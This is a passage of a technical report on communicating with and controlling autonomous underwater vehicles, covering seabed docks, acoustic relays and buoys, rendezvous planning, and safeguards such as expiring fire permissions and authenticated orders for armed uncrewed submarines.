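| Strong current | NTNU had to wait for periods of weaker flow | time the return to the tide |
| Blocked view | fish swam in front of the markers, and equipment covered some of them | more markers, or another attempt |
| Poor visibility | the NTNU vehicle lost sight of the markers as it rounded a corner of the dock | a wider path, or lights |
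| Magnetic interference | metal in the structure probably disturbed the compass | a better motion sensor |
| Navigation error | the Shenyang vehicle missed when it relied on its motion sensors | corrections by sound |
| Sunlight | Purdue's software mistook bright water for the lamp | a deeper dock, or a return at night |
| Waves | in earlier tests near the surface, waves pushed a docked vehicle out again | a deeper dock, or a stronger latch |

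Purdue's researchers say that no docking method can guarantee success, so their software plans a new approach after each miss. If every attempt has a 70 percent chance of success and failures are independent, two attempts succeed 91 percent of the time and three succeed 97 percent. Retrying helps when a fish blocks the camera, because the fish will probably have moved by the next attempt, but a current that is too strong may last for hours and cause repeated failures.

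Damage to a vehicle can cause every docking attempt to fail. In February 2025, a US Navy vehicle repeatedly failed to return to a submarine's torpedo tube in a Norwegian fjord. *USS Delaware Completes First Yellow Moray UUV Operations* (Cole, 2025) reports that technicians found a damaged part only after a support vessel had picked up the vehicle.

The software needs a rule for ending a docking attempt. In sea trials of a dock towed behind a ship, the vehicle abandoned its final approach if it went too far, could no longer detect the dock's lights or did not register a latch in time (Marine Technology Magazine, 2021). The planner must also reserve enough energy for several attempts and, if they all fail, for the vehicle to surface and call for help.

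### Crewed submarines as moving docks

The towed dock, built by ISE, succeeded six times. It had a target cone half a meter across and a two-part cable that reduced the effect of waves on the dock. Returning to a submarine is harder because the vehicle may have to fit into a torpedo tube, and a covert submarine cannot freely broadcast its position. Irani adds that small diesel submarines in coastal water operate close to the surface, where waves move them more.

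The USS Delaware succeeded later in the same deployment, after the Navy shipped the vehicle, a REMUS 600, to the United States for repair and returned it to the submarine. The vehicle then completed three missions of about 6 to 10 hours each, leaving and returning through the torpedo tube without help from divers. Cole calls this the first time a deployed submarine had launched and recovered a vehicle this way to complete a tactical objective.

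Britain is developing the same ability under Project Scylla, which aims to use a standard 533-millimeter tube while the submarine is submerged and moving. Scott reports in *UK sets IOC goal for submarine AUV launch and recovery capability* that HMS Astute launched and recovered an Iver4 900, made by the US company L3Harris, in the Mediterranean in May 2025. Scott dates an earlier trial to December 2024, while Naval News' *UK Royal Navy Completes 2nd Trial of SSN UUV Launch-and-Recovery Capability Development* dates it to November. The UK Ministry of Defence plans to have a first usable version in service in the 2026–27 financial year, which ends in March 2027.

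The United States is paying for two systems. Daigle (2026), in *Autonomous underwater vehicle delivery system garners U.S. DIU contract*, reports an award to L3Harris in March 2026. Baird Maritime's *US DoD unit selects technology for submarine-launched drones* reports another award to HII, which makes the REMUS. In July 2025, a newer HII vehicle entered a mock-up of a submarine's torpedo tube in Seneca Lake, New York.

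These trials show that recovery is possible, but three missions by one vehicle are too few to estimate reliably how often recovery would fail. A failure would also be more serious in wartime, because there would be no support vessel waiting off a hostile coast to rescue the vehicle, as there was in the fjord, and a submarine that stays to help with further attempts increases its own risk of detection.

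The main difference in control between a submarine and a seabed dock is that the submarine's crew can repair the vehicle, read its data, change its orders or keep it aboard without waiting for shore. But the Delaware's vehicle followed a preprogrammed mission, and to recall it, headquarters would first have had to reach the submarine, which was itself mostly out of contact.

### Travel time and the wait for orders

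A vehicle that works a distance d from its dock, at speed v and with endurance E, spends this share of each mission traveling:

share = 2d/(vE)

Purdue's researchers estimate that most propeller-driven vehicles can run for 12 to 24 hours. The table assumes 20 hours of travel at 3 knots (5.6 kilometers per hour), followed by 8 hours of charging.

| Distance from dock to work area | Travel, both ways | Share of the mission | Working time in each 28-hour cycle |
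|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1.8 hours | 9% | 18.2 hours |
| 10 km | 3.6 hours | 18% | 16.4 hours |
| 25 km | 9.0 hours | 45% | 11.0 hours |
| 50 km | 18.0 hours | 90% | 2.0 hours |

Currents make this worse, because the vehicle loses more time against the flow than it gains with it. A steady current of 1 knot along the 25-kilometer route raises the travel time from 9.0 to 10.1 hours. The table also includes no reserve for failed dockings, so 50 kilometers is beyond the practical limit for this vehicle.

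The deeper a vehicle works, the more time it can save by docking instead of surfacing. In the 100 minutes that a vehicle at 3,000 meters needs to surface and return, it could travel to a seabed dock 4.6 kilometers away and return at 3 knots. At 100 meters, surfacing and returning would take little more than three minutes, so the dock would have to be within about 150 meters to be as quick. Docks therefore suit repeated work at one deep site, such as inspecting wells, much better than long surveys.

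Rough weather is another reason to use a dock. Saipem says that Hydrone-R helped bring a well at Njord into service in late 2025 while waves reached 12.5 meters. A glider might be unable to complete a call in such a sea. A dock costs $1 million to $2 million, according to JPT, and its owner can recover that by sending fewer ships.

A dock is a poor replacement for frequent check-ins, however. In the 28-hour cycle above, an order reaches the vehicle at once while it is charging, but can take up to 20 hours to reach it if the vehicle has just left. The average wait is 7.1 hours, compared with 3 hours for a vehicle that surfaces every six hours. An operator who needs faster recall has to add surfacings or another communications link during the mission.

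Docking underwater keeps a covert vehicle away from radar and cameras at the surface, but the vehicle keeps returning to the same place. Anyone who finds the dock can wait there, damage it or follow a vehicle home. The acoustic signals that guide a vehicle also help a listener find the dock, and a buoy shows passing ships where it is. Keeping the dock silent until a vehicle is due can reduce this risk, but it makes it harder for a vehicle to return early after a fault. If someone destroys the dock, every vehicle that depends on it needs another way to get home.

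### Custody as a form of control

When a vehicle surfaces and nobody answers, it usually continues its mission. A dock can instead hold the vehicle until a person approves the next mission. If the pilot is asleep or the link to shore fails, the vehicle stays docked, with no risk of drifting or being picked up by a passing boat.

The 1998 dock could start a mission in response to a new order from shore, a reading from its own sensors, or a schedule the team had loaded in advance. People on shore could switch off the sensor trigger. The schedule was there partly so that missions would continue if communication failed. This was sensible for a remote ocean survey, but it meant that a vehicle could leave the dock when nobody on shore could stop it. An operator who wants human approval for every mission has to remove that fallback.

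The magnets in NTNU's dock held the vehicle while currents outside the dock reached 0.8 meters per second, but the vehicle could break free with its own thrusters. Such magnets therefore cannot restrain a vehicle whose software starts a mission by mistake. To keep that vehicle docked, the dock needs a lock the vehicle cannot open or a way to cut the vehicle's power.

A dock that can switch a vehicle off and back on can also clear a software fault by restarting it. The NTNU vehicle switches on only when a magnet is held against its hull, so the team built an electromagnet into the dock. They still left the vehicle on throughout the trial because it might have drifted away while off.

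Holding a vehicle in a dock also lets operators inspect it. The Shenyang dock has an underwater camera, and a similar camera could show a missing wing or a tangled net that the vehicle's own sensors had not detected. A camera cannot show every fault, and people may still have to bring the vehicle to the surface to examine or repair it.

None of this helps with a vehicle that does not come back, and a serious fault makes a return less likely. The 1998 dock's schedule included the length of each mission, so its controller could calculate when the vehicle was due. An operator can use that time to raise an alarm if the vehicle is late, after allowing for a few failed docking attempts. If the dock contacts shore only every two hours, the alarm may be two hours late.

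## Meeting relay vehicles and buoys

A dock gives a vehicle hours of contact, but only in one place. A gateway can go to the area where the vehicle works and pass it orders while it stays submerged. If the vehicle is in range and listening, a pilot can recall it without waiting for the next check-in window.

### From a satellite message to sound

A gateway has a radio antenna above the water, an acoustic modem below it and a small computer connecting the two. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) describes one used in a Scottish sea loch. Its software repacks each message from the modem and sends it by Wi-Fi to every computer connected to the relay. To send an order to a vehicle, the software packs it into an acoustic message, and the modem transmits it through the water. A satellite gateway works similarly, with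 an Iridium terminal instead of Wi-Fi. Any machine could connect to the Scottish relay, so a vehicle that takes orders through such a relay should check that each order is genuine.

The modems in Scotland could send up to 13.9 kilobits per second over at most 3,500 meters. Actual traffic can be much slower. In November 2025, a team from Pisa, Padua and the Italian Navy had a submerged vehicle send 100 packets of 64 bytes in about eight and a half minutes, or roughly 100 bits per second (Cosimo, Costa and colleagues, 2026, *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*). The table compares the two rates, assuming no data is lost.

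| Message | Size | At 13.9 kilobits per second | At the pace of the Italian trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order or status report | 64 bytes | 0.04 seconds | one packet, every 5 seconds |
| The Slocum glider ru39's data from its May check-in | 34 kilobytes | 20 seconds | 45 minutes |
| One photograph | 1 megabyte | 10 minutes | 22 hours |

A position, depth, time and serial number take up about 16 bytes, so a 64-byte order still has room for a code that proves who sent it. A vehicle can usually hold its images until it docks or surfaces.

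### Buoys that page a submerged vessel

Deep Siren, a system that the US company Raytheon developed in the late 2000s, lets people on shore initiate contact with a submarine. According to Scientific American's *Navy Mulls New Way to Enhance, Hide Submarine Communications*, someone on shore calls a floating buoy through Iridium. The buoy plays the message as tones below 2 kilohertz, and the submarine's sonar picks them up. Both ends have the same vocabulary list, so software can turn words into tones and back. With a list of 1,024 words, each word would need 10 bits, so a ten-word order would take less than 13 bytes.

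The buoy is about a meter long and floats for up to three days. A submarine can eject it through its trash disposal unit, then continue at speed without raising an antenna. A Raytheon manager said that an urgent message might otherwise be delayed eight hours until the submarine came near the surface. But operators on shore can page the submarine only while a working buoy is in range, so somebody has to keep replacing the buoys.

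In June 2008 a US submarine launched 12 buoys at a test range in the Bahamas. Raytheon (2008) reports that a team in Norfolk, Virginia, delivered several hundred messages over the whole test series and that performance exceeded requirements. The company gives neither the requirements nor the number of failed messages. The Royal Navy used Deep Siren during a 2009 deployment to send a submarine the positions of friendly and enemy forces, according to DefenceTalk. Shephard Media's *Raytheon DeepSiren closes submarine communications gap* reports that the system also worked under Arctic ice in a 2011 exercise.

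Scientific American says the buoys can send and receive, but Raytheon describes only a receiver aboard the submarine. If the link is one-way, operators on shore get no confirmation. Under the same Navy program, Lockheed Martin (2009) won a contract for an untethered gateway buoy that carries data both ways and for two tethered types that let a submarine use chat and email.

An uncrewed vehicle could use the same method, but probably at shorter range, because it has no room for a submarine's large sonar. It would also have to keep its receiver on between check-in windows, which uses energy.

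### Relays that move and vehicles that carry data

A free-floating buoy in a current of 0.1 meters per second drifts 26 kilometers in three days, but a wave-powered relay can hold its position. The best-known design, the Wave Glider, has a float at the surface and a set of fins on a cable several meters below. As waves lift and drop the float, the fins turn the motion into forward thrust, and solar panels power the electronics. The Wave Glider can stay at sea for months but averages only 1 to 2 knots. It can't keep up with a survey vehicle traveling at 3 to 5 knots, so the planner has to station it where the survey vehicle will pass.

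Some experimental vehicles collect messages underwater, then leave the water to send them to a satellite, and can't do both at once. *Contact-Limited Throughput of a Buoyless Acoustic-to-LEO Gateway With Anticipatory Preparation* (Khalil, 2026) models one such vehicle on a 14-minute cycle, with a satellite in view for about four minutes. If the vehicle stops listening only when the satellite appears, it delivers 6.1 kilobits per second and misses 15 percent of satellite passes completely. If it stops a minute earlier, it delivers 12.5 kilobits per second and misses 2.6 percent. An ideal gateway that stayed at the surface would deliver 20 kilobits per second. All these figures are based on assumed values rather than measurements.

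Khalil also finds that the timetable that moves the most data is not the most reliable one. In a case with slower preparation, throughput is highest if the vehicle stops listening 98 seconds before the pass. For a 95 percent chance of sending a one-megabit load in a single pass, it must stop 118 seconds before. An operator who mainly needs dependable contact should accept the lower throughput.

A data ferry carries messages in its memory from one vehicle or sensor to another, or to a gateway. It can move gigabytes, but slowly. A ferry that shuttles without stopping between a gateway and a work area 10 kilometers away, at 1.5 meters per second, takes 1.9 hours each way. An order issued at a random moment waits an average of 1.9 hours for the ferry to return to the gateway, then takes another 1.9 hours to deliver. The longest total delay is 5.6 hours. Ferries are much better for collecting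 data than for delivering a recall order.

### Planning a rendezvous

Suppose a vehicle has to travel 20 kilometers at 1.5 meters per second to meet a relay at 14:00. The trip takes 3 hours and 42 minutes in still water. A current of 0.1 meters per second adds about 16 minutes if it runs against the vehicle, or cuts about 14 minutes if it runs in the same direction. The plan below allows for the current and some other delays.

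| Decision | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Place | a fixed point, with the vehicle at 30 meters | the depth should suit the sound link |
| Time | 14:00 | both sides need the same clock |
| Tolerance | within 2 kilometers of the relay | beyond this, messages may not arrive |
| Waiting time | 13:30 to 14:30 | covers the 16-minute delay with some margin |
| Fallback | surface at 15:00, get a fix and call by satellite | a new fix removes the error that may have caused the miss |
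| Confirmation | the vehicle sends "proceed" or "cancel" | the relay can leave early if the vehicle isn't coming |

A vehicle that missed the first meeting because it was 5 kilometers off course will probably miss the fallback meeting too, unless it gets a new position fix in between, at the surface or from an acoustic beacon.

*Online Path Planning for AUV Rendezvous in Dynamic Cluttered Undersea Environment* (Zadeh, Yazdani and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple protocol for confirming a rendezvous. A larger vehicle, the leader, follows a rectangular course and keeps broadcasting its position, course, depth and the meeting time. A smaller vehicle, the follower, circles until it receives a broadcast. It then searches for a route that avoids obstacles, stays within the follower's limits and gets it there on time. If it finds one, it replies "proceed" and sets off. Otherwise it replies "cancel"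 and waits for the next broadcast.

During the trip, the follower measures the current and obstacles around it and improves the old route instead of starting again. If the new route breaks a limit, it keeps the old one. In the hardest simulation, the follower had to reach the meeting in 1,800 seconds, give or take 300, moving at 2.5 meters per second through changing currents and moving obstacles. Zadeh and colleagues tried four search algorithms, and all found a safe route that arrived within the tolerance. They also found that routes were much more likely to fail when the current changed far faster than the planner could update them.

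The simulations assume a perfect communications link, so they don't test what happens if the leader misses the answer. More confirmations can't remove the doubt completely, because the sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived. The planner therefore has to decide in advance what the leader does if it hears no answer. Suppose each message has a 90 percent chance of arriving and the follower always finds a route. If the leader attends only after hearing "proceed", both vehicles attend 81 percent of the time. If it attends unless it hears "cancel", both attend 90 percent of the time. The second rule is usually better for a relay that can wait safely, since waiting for a vehicle that doesn't come does less harm than leaving one alone at the meeting point.

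### The error budget

An error budget adds up everything that could keep the two sides out of range. For a vehicle that has been underwater for time t:

position error = (fv + u)t

Here v is the vehicle's speed, f is its navigation error as a fraction of distance traveled, and u is the speed of any current its software doesn't account for. The formula assumes the worst case, in which both errors are in the same direction.

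At 1.5 meters per second, a vehicle travels 130 kilometers in 24 hours. If its navigation error is 0.5 percent of that distance, it ends up about 650 meters from its intended position, well within a modem range of 2 kilometers. An unmodeled current of 0.1 meters per second carries it another 8.6 kilometers away.

| Unmodeled current | Position error after 24 hours | Time until the error reaches 2 km |
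|---|---|---|
| none | 0.65 km | 74 hours |
| 0.01 m/s | 1.5 km | 32 hours |
| 0.05 m/s | 5.0 km | 9.7 hours |
| 0.1 m/s | 9.3 km | 5.2 hours |

The current matters so much because it acts all the time, even if the vehicle stops to save energy. A vehicle close to the seabed can bounce sound off the bottom to measure its speed over the ground, which already includes the current. In deep water the bottom may be out of range, so the vehicle can measure only its speed through the water. The planner should then schedule a fix or an earlier meeting, because a better compass would do little to reduce the largest error, which comes from the current.

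If the relay drifts while it waits, the vehicle has less room for position error. With up to 500 meters of relay drift, the vehicle's own error must stay within 1,500 meters. In an unmodeled current of 0.1 meters per second, that shortens the longest safe gap from 5.2 hours to 3.9. A relay with propulsion and a satellite fix can avoid this by holding its position. It can also search for a late vehicle if it knows roughly which way the current has been running.

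Modem reception also falls off gradually with distance. In the Italian trial, 98 of 100 packets arrived when the vehicles started 120 meters apart, and 78 when they started 265 meters apart. In two runs at about a kilometer, only 9 and 15 arrived. Nobody measured how far the vehicles drifted after diving, and the signal depended on which way they were facing.

A short order can get through even a link this bad if the sender repeats it. If 9 percent of packets arrive and losses are independent, sending the order 32 times gives a 95 percent chance that at least one copy arrives. At the pace of the Italian trial, that takes less than three minutes. Sending ru39's 34 kilobytes over the same link would take more than eight hours. A planner could therefore set a wider tolerance for a meeting that only has to deliver an order than for one that has to collect data.

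### Letting the work set the next meeting

Veronika Yordanova developed a method called synchronous rendezvous for groups of vehicles that hunt mines. Valdenegro-Toro, De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Results from the Robocademy ITN*, summarize it with an example of three vehicles. Each searches its own area by moving back and forth in parallel lines. They then meet and share the locations of possible mines. One vehicle inspects these while the other two divide the next search area. The time needed for the inspections sets the time of the next meeting, and the two searchers plan routes they can finish by then.

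In simulations, vehicles using the method coped better with unexpected work than vehicles with fixed tasks. The disadvantage is the travel time, which *Synchronous rendezvous technique for multi-vehicle mine countermeasure operations* (Yordanova and Griffiths, 2015) weighs against the benefit of sharing information. If a vehicle travels 1 kilometer each way at 1.5 meters per second, each meeting takes 22 minutes. That is 19 percent of its time if the group meets every two hours and 6 percent if it meets every six. *Rendezvous planning for multiple autonomous underwater vehicles using a Markov decision process* (Yordanova, Griffiths and Hailes, 2017) describes a later version that plans further ahead by estimating how much inspection work is still to come.

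The meetings also give an operator a regular chance to check on the whole group through one gateway. But the next meeting comes later when the vehicles find more objects, so the operator would be out of contact longest in a dense minefield. This schedule therefore also needs a limit on the time between meetings, set by the longest acceptable wait for a recall. The vehicles would leave any unfinished inspections for the next round.

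### Operators at the other end of a relay

People have started and redirected real vehicles through surface relays, mostly over short distances. In the Scottish trials, an operator in an onshore control room sent a start command through a small surface vehicle to an Iver-3, a torpedo-shaped survey vehicle. The operator followed the survey on a map and typed questions about its progress into a chat program, which answered in plain English. The chat program couldn't give orders; commands such as "abort to recovery point" went through separate mapping software.

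Robb and colleagues needed six days of trials to get everything working together, and some of the problems came from testing in simulation first. The simulated vehicle was always available by Wi-Fi, so the chat software wasn't ready for intermittent contact. The software also misread the real vehicle's satellite position because the data format was different. The relay had its own control software on a separate laptop, so the people on shore had a second vehicle to look after.

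In the Italian trial, the operator sat in a laboratory on a navy ship and listened to the vehicles' messages through a buoy. After the first 100 packets, the operator sent a trigger, which traveled by Wi-Fi and then by sound. The trigger made the lead vehicle dive to 40 meters to find the depth where sound traveled slowest, since sound tends to stay near that depth. The lead vehicle then sent the second vehicle a command to move to that depth, repeating it every five seconds. The second vehicle carried out the command once and ignored the repeats.

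The commands worked, but the change of depth may not have helped. At about a kilometer, the number of packets received rose from 15 to 17 in one run and from 9 to 15 in the other, which could easily be chance. At 120 meters, the number fell from 98 to 59. Cosimo and colleagues' simulations predicted a much larger benefit at a kilometer than the sea trial showed.

Continuous steering is possible at close range. In *Wireless teleoperation of HSURF artificial fish in complex paths* (2024), operators guided a robotic fish through gates a meter wide. Their computer sent a command every 1.6 seconds on average, first over Wi-Fi and then by sound. Losing a message mattered only if the command had just changed, because otherwise the fish was already carrying out that command. A survey vehicle moving at 1.5 meters per second would travel 2.4 meters between such commands, which is fine in open water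 but risky beside a structure.

### The US Navy's NEREUS project

A single gateway with an ordinary modem covers only a few kilometers. To reach farther without surfacing, vehicles need other vehicles or seabed devices to relay their messages. In a February 2026 request to companies, *Networked Expeditionary Routing and Exchange for Undersea Systems (NEREUS)* (2026), the U.S. Navy asked for a prototype network of this kind. The network is to add routing to acoustic equipment the Navy already has, so that messages can travel beyond a direct link between two points. It should connect uncrewed vehicles, fixed and moving sensors, and other equipment spread over a wide area.

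The project includes laboratory and sea demonstrations. DefenseScoop's *Navy eyes extended subsea network to link up its arsenal* (2026) connects the project to the Navy's plan to make sensors and weapons harder to target by spreading them over many ships, aircraft and vehicles. The Navy wanted mature technology and gave companies 16 days to respond.

The notice sets no target for range, delay or the share of messages that must arrive, though whether an operator could rely on NEREUS for a recall would depend on all three. If each link delivers 90 percent of messages and failures are independent, a message crossing four links arrives 66 percent of the time, or 96 percent if every link can try twice. Each extra attempt adds delay and puts more sound in the water.

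Navy SBIR's *Low-Cost Bottoming Seabed Nodes for Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Support* (2026), a separate request from May, gives more detail about what such a network might carry. The Navy wants seabed devices that last at least a year at depths of up to 300 meters. Each would have a slow link for long distances and a fast one for nearby vehicles. The network should store and distribute items smaller than 1 kilobyte, and store larger items, up to 100 kilobytes, without distributing them. An order could therefore spread through the network, while data like ru39's would stay on one device until a vehicle collected it.

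The Navy based the devices' size on the system that the Orca XLUUV uses to lay mines covertly, so an XLUUV could set up the network without a ship. One company pointed out that commercial modems usually work at higher frequencies than the long-range link requires. The Navy replied that companies should propose a solution and justify it.

### Do relays only move the exposure?

The main objection to relays is that they are exposed in place of the vehicle. A glider that surfaces four times a day is visible for a total of 20 to 40 minutes, whereas a relay that stays afloat is visible all day, or 36 to 72 times as long. Radar and satellites can detect it in the same ways as a surfaced vehicle. Anyone with a hydrophone in range can also hear the acoustic messages, and encryption hides only their content. In *Chirps, Clicks, and Neural Nets*, Strachan warns that an acoustic message can reveal its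 sender's location or presence.

The reply is that finding a relay is not the same as finding the vehicle. A relay can be cheap, look like any other buoy and carry nothing secret. If the vehicle only listens, a searcher who finds the relay knows just that a vehicle may be somewhere within range. The size of that area depends on the system:

| Gateway | Stated range | Area a searcher would have to cover |
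|---|---|---|
| Modem in the Scottish trials | 3.5 km | 38 square kilometers |
| L3Harris' *Communication using underwater ultrasonic wireless* | 10 km | 314 square kilometers |
| Deep Siren | 240 km | about 181,000 square kilometers |

Scientific American gives Deep Siren's range as both 175 miles and 240 kilometers, which don't match, and the actual range depends on the water. Even so, long-range paging clearly hides a vehicle much better than an ordinary modem does. A relay using an ordinary modem has to be close to the vehicle, so a searcher who finds the relay knows roughly where to look.

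A vehicle that answers gives up much of this protection. It can make its answer harder to notice by sending short bursts at irregular times, aiming the sound in a narrow beam, or spreading the signal over many frequencies. Strachan also describes signals that imitate dolphins, whales or snapping shrimp. Their success depends on local noise and on how temperature, salt and the seabed bend and absorb the sound, so a signal that is hidden in one bay may be easy to detect in another.

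A weaker signal is also harder for the relay to detect. If sound spreads evenly in all directions and absorption is small, cutting the power to a quarter halves the range, so the relay has to come closer. A narrow beam avoids this, but the vehicle then needs the relay's location. After a day underwater, the vehicle's estimate of its own position may be off by several kilometers, which may cause it to aim the beam the wrong way.

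The fallback plan can also expose the vehicles. If every vehicle surfaces when it can't find its relay, an adversary can bring them all up by removing one buoy or jamming its signal. A covert vehicle should instead move away from the meeting point and wait an unpredictable time before surfacing. The longest acceptable wait for a recall has to include that delay.

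## Armed vehicles and orders that go out of date

On a survey mission, a recall that arrives a few hours late usually does little harm, but an armed vehicle can fire a torpedo in that time. A torpedo at 40 knots runs 10 nautical miles in 15 minutes, while a vehicle that surfaces four times a day is out of contact for six hours at a time. People on shore therefore can't rely on a check-in window to stop a shot, but they can use it to decide whether the vehicle may shoot before the next window, at what, and where.

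Mines are even harder to take back, because recalling an XLUUV at its next window does not retrieve any mines it has already laid.

### The torpedo firing from XV Excalibur

On 13 September 2026 the British XLUUV Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo at a test range in Scotland. The British government called it the first launch of a heavyweight torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel by either Britain or the United States (Allison, 2026, *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*). The trial was part of AUKUS, a security partnership between those two countries and Australia. Military Times (2026) reports that the torpedo was too long for Excalibur's payload bay and appears to have hung from a cradle under the hull.

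The British government also described the launch as a live firing, but the US Navy said the weapon was an exercise torpedo, a type that normally carries instruments instead of a warhead. Officials quoted in Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) said the trial had validated the weapon's mechanical, electrical and software integration. This means the vehicle could carry the torpedo, exchange data with it and release it. The officials did not claim to have tested how a commander would authorize a shot on patrol.

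Public accounts of the AUKUS torpedo test give little detail about how the firing was commanded. The Maritime Executive's *AUKUS Partners Test-Fire Torpedo From Drone Submarine off Scotland* (2026) describes a remote firing, while Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* describes a special management system on Excalibur that fired and controlled the torpedo. Both may be right, if a person sent the command and the system carried it out. The accounts don't specify where any such person was, how the command reached the vehicle, or how late someone could have cancelled it. Contact is also easy on a test range, where a support boat can stay near the vehicle throughout.

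The follow-on, Project CUTLASS, will use Anduril's Dive-XL. The US Navy says the project will cover command-and-control architectures, tactical scenarios and further work on payloads. Command is harder on this vehicle because it can travel for weeks without surfacing. There is also some time pressure, because the three countries expect the first capabilities from a wider payload project to enter service from 2027, with strike among the possible uses, according to UKPOL's *AUKUS Partners Announce New Underwater Drone Project*.

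### Controlling Excalibur from Australia

In July 2025, operators in Australia, more than 10,000 miles from Excalibur's home port of Plymouth, controlled the vehicle in British waters. The Royal Navy (2025) says it successfully tested communication with the submerged vehicle, but does not say how the link worked. The Maritime Executive also found it unclear what technology carried the link or how the vehicle and the control center shared information about the vehicle's surroundings.

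Ordinary radio could not have reached a fully submerged hull, so the last part of the link probably used sound, a cable, or an antenna at or near the surface. A vehicle on patrol could use a cable or an acoustic gateway only where somebody had installed one, and an antenna at the surface would make the vehicle easier to detect.

The distance to Australia is easy to cover, because satellites and cables can carry an order around the world in less time than sound takes to travel the last few kilometers underwater. The trial showed that an operator can be far from the vehicle, but the vehicle may still need to be close to the equipment that keeps it in contact.

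### How permission ages

A ship at 15 knots covers 180 nautical miles in 12 hours, so a picture of the traffic quickly becomes useless, as the table shows. The last column uses the surfacing planner's formula, e^(−rt), assuming a new ship enters the permitted area once every 10 hours on average (r = 0.1).

| Age of the picture | Distance a ship may have moved | Area it could be in | Chance that no new ship has entered |
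|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 nautical miles | 700 square nautical miles | 90% |
| 3 hours | 45 | 6,400 | 74% |
| 6 hours | 90 | 25,000 | 55% |
| 12 hours | 180 | 102,000 | 30% |
| 24 hours | 360 | 407,000 | 9% |

Ships also leave the permitted area. If it is 20 nautical miles across, a ship at 15 knots crosses it in 80 minutes, so after six hours the area may contain none of the ships the commander saw.

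The vehicle can partly update its picture of its surroundings by listening for engines or raising a camera, but it can't detect a change in the political situation. On 4 May 1945 German commanders ordered the U-boats to stop attacking. Three days later U-2336 sank two merchant ships off the Scottish coast, and its captain said the order had never arrived. The crew could see the ships but, by his account, didn't know they no longer had permission to sink them.

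A planner can turn the table around to find how long permission should last. If q is the highest acceptable chance that a new ship has entered, the longest safe age of the picture is:

L = −ln(1 − q)/r

With q at 5 percent, L is 31 minutes if a new ship arrives every 10 hours, almost 9 hours if one arrives every week, and about five days in very empty water, where one arrives every 100 days. The choice of area therefore matters far more than any likely change to the surfacing schedule. Recognition software that correctly rules out nine in ten newcomers as targets raises L from 31 minutes to about five hours in the first case. It does not help with a ceasefire, which needs a separate and possibly shorter limit.

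### Safeguards during the gap

The vehicle's permission to fire can expire at a set time unless a human renews it at a check-in window. This applies the `$N_DIVES` idea to a weapon, so the vehicle stops by default if it hears nothing.

Suppose windows come every 12 hours and the vehicle misses 5 percent of them, independently. If permission lasts 12 hours, the weapon is available 95 percent of the time. If it lasts 24 hours, one missed window doesn't cause it to lapse, and availability rises to 99.75 percent. But a permission that headquarters has withdrawn can then stay in force for up to 24 hours. A navy that wants its weapons available will be tempted to choose the longer limit.

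The time limit on a permission has to start when the commander reviews the situation. If it starts when the vehicle receives the order, and the order has waited up to 12 hours on shore, a 12-hour permission can rest on information that is 24 hours old by the time it expires. A human, not a script, also has to renew the permission each time.

An armed vehicle can easily keep time without satellite signals, which an enemy could fake. A cheap quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by less than a minute in a month. Restarts are a bigger danger. The glider sbu01 lost part of its battery count when its software restarted, and an armed vehicle that loses its expiry time in the same way should treat the permission as expired.

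**Limits of area and target type.** A limit on area is only as accurate as the vehicle's estimate of its position. In the earlier example with an unmodeled current, that estimate was off by 9.3 kilometers after 24 hours, so the software would have to keep the vehicle's estimated position at least that far inside every boundary. A torpedo that can run another 18.5 kilometers increases the margin to almost 28 kilometers on each side. The vehicle would then have nowhere to fire from in an area 40 kilometers wide, unless the software also restricted the direction or length of the torpedo's run.

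Limiting an armed vehicle to certain types of target depends on its software recognizing them, and when those targets are rare, many of its identifications can be wrong. If one ship in 50 is an enemy warship, software that recognizes it 98 percent of the time and mistakes 2 percent of the other ships for it will be wrong in half of its identifications on average. The same software would do much better in an area that merchant ships avoid.

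If weapons stay locked until a fresh order arrives, the vehicle finds a target, reports it and waits for a person to release the weapon. This gives the most control but is the hardest to use. If contact and a decision take 30 minutes, a ship at 15 knots moves 7.5 nautical miles while an XLUUV at 3 knots covers 1.5. The target may be out of range by the time the order comes, and the vehicle exposes itself close to a warship when it calls. Waiting for a fresh order is much more practical when the target is a ship at anchor.

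Headquarters can recall a vehicle at its next check-in window. A receive-only window is enough, but headquarters then gets no confirmation that the order arrived. Recall is the weakest of the four safeguards because it is the only one that fails dangerously when a message doesn't arrive.

| Safeguard | If the vehicle misses a window | If someone forges an order |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring permission | the weapon locks at the set time, so jamming can disarm the vehicle | a false renewal keeps the weapon available |
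| Area and target limits | they still apply, but the traffic inside the area has changed | a false order could widen them, unless the vehicle refuses to change them at sea |
| Locked until a fresh order | the vehicle can't fire | one false order can release the weapon |
| Recall | the vehicle stays armed and on patrol | the vehicle may deliver itself to the enemy |

The table gives reasons to combine these methods. Expiry covers the main weakness of recall, and limits that nobody can widen after launch reduce the harm a false release order can do. But a commander with a good reason to widen the area would have to bring the vehicle home first.

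Each order needs a code that only headquarters can produce, so that enemies can't forge it. A short code made with a shared secret key takes up about 16 bytes and fits easily into a 64-byte acoustic packet. But the vehicle has to carry the key, so anyone who captures the vehicle may be able to forge orders. If each vehicle has its own key, a captured key can be used only to forge orders to that vehicle. A public-key signature avoids the problem, because the vehicle carries only what it needs to check signatures. However, a common type of signature takes up 64 bytes, which fills the packet, so the order needs a second one.

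An enemy can also record a genuine permission and play it back later. Giving each permission a serial number and an expiry time defeats this attack. The safest design for recalls sends the vehicle only to places loaded into its memory before launch, so that a false recall wastes a mission but doesn't hand the vehicle and its torpedo to the enemy.

### When the controlling ship is lost

In October 2026, a US Navy carrier group became the first to take an uncrewed surface vessel on a deployment. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the question of what happens to such vessels if the ship controlling them is lost.

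If the ship commanding an armed underwater vehicle sinks, the vehicle receives no signal at its next check-in window, and its software can't distinguish the sinking from a storm or a broken antenna. If its permission to attack expires, the vehicle locks its weapon and goes home or to a safe waiting place. Without a time limit, it may keep hunting for targets even though the commander who gave the order is dead.

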